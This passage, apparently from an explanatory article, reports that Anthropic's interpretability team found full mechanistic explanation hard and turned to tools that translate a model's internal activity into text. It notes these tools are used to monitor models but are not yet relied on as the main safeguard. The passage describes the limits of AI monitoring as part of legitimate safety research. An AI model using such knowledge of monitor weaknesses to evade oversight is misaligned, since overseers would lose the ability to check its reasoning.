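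To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would have to follow what happened inside the model, which they can so far do only in part. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic carried out the pre-eclampsia experiment, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team has therefore turned to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses these tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation such as "now treat the puzzle as a problem about octonions" would be the most direct evidence yet of a frame-shift in a machine, but researchers would first have to establish that it was accurate.
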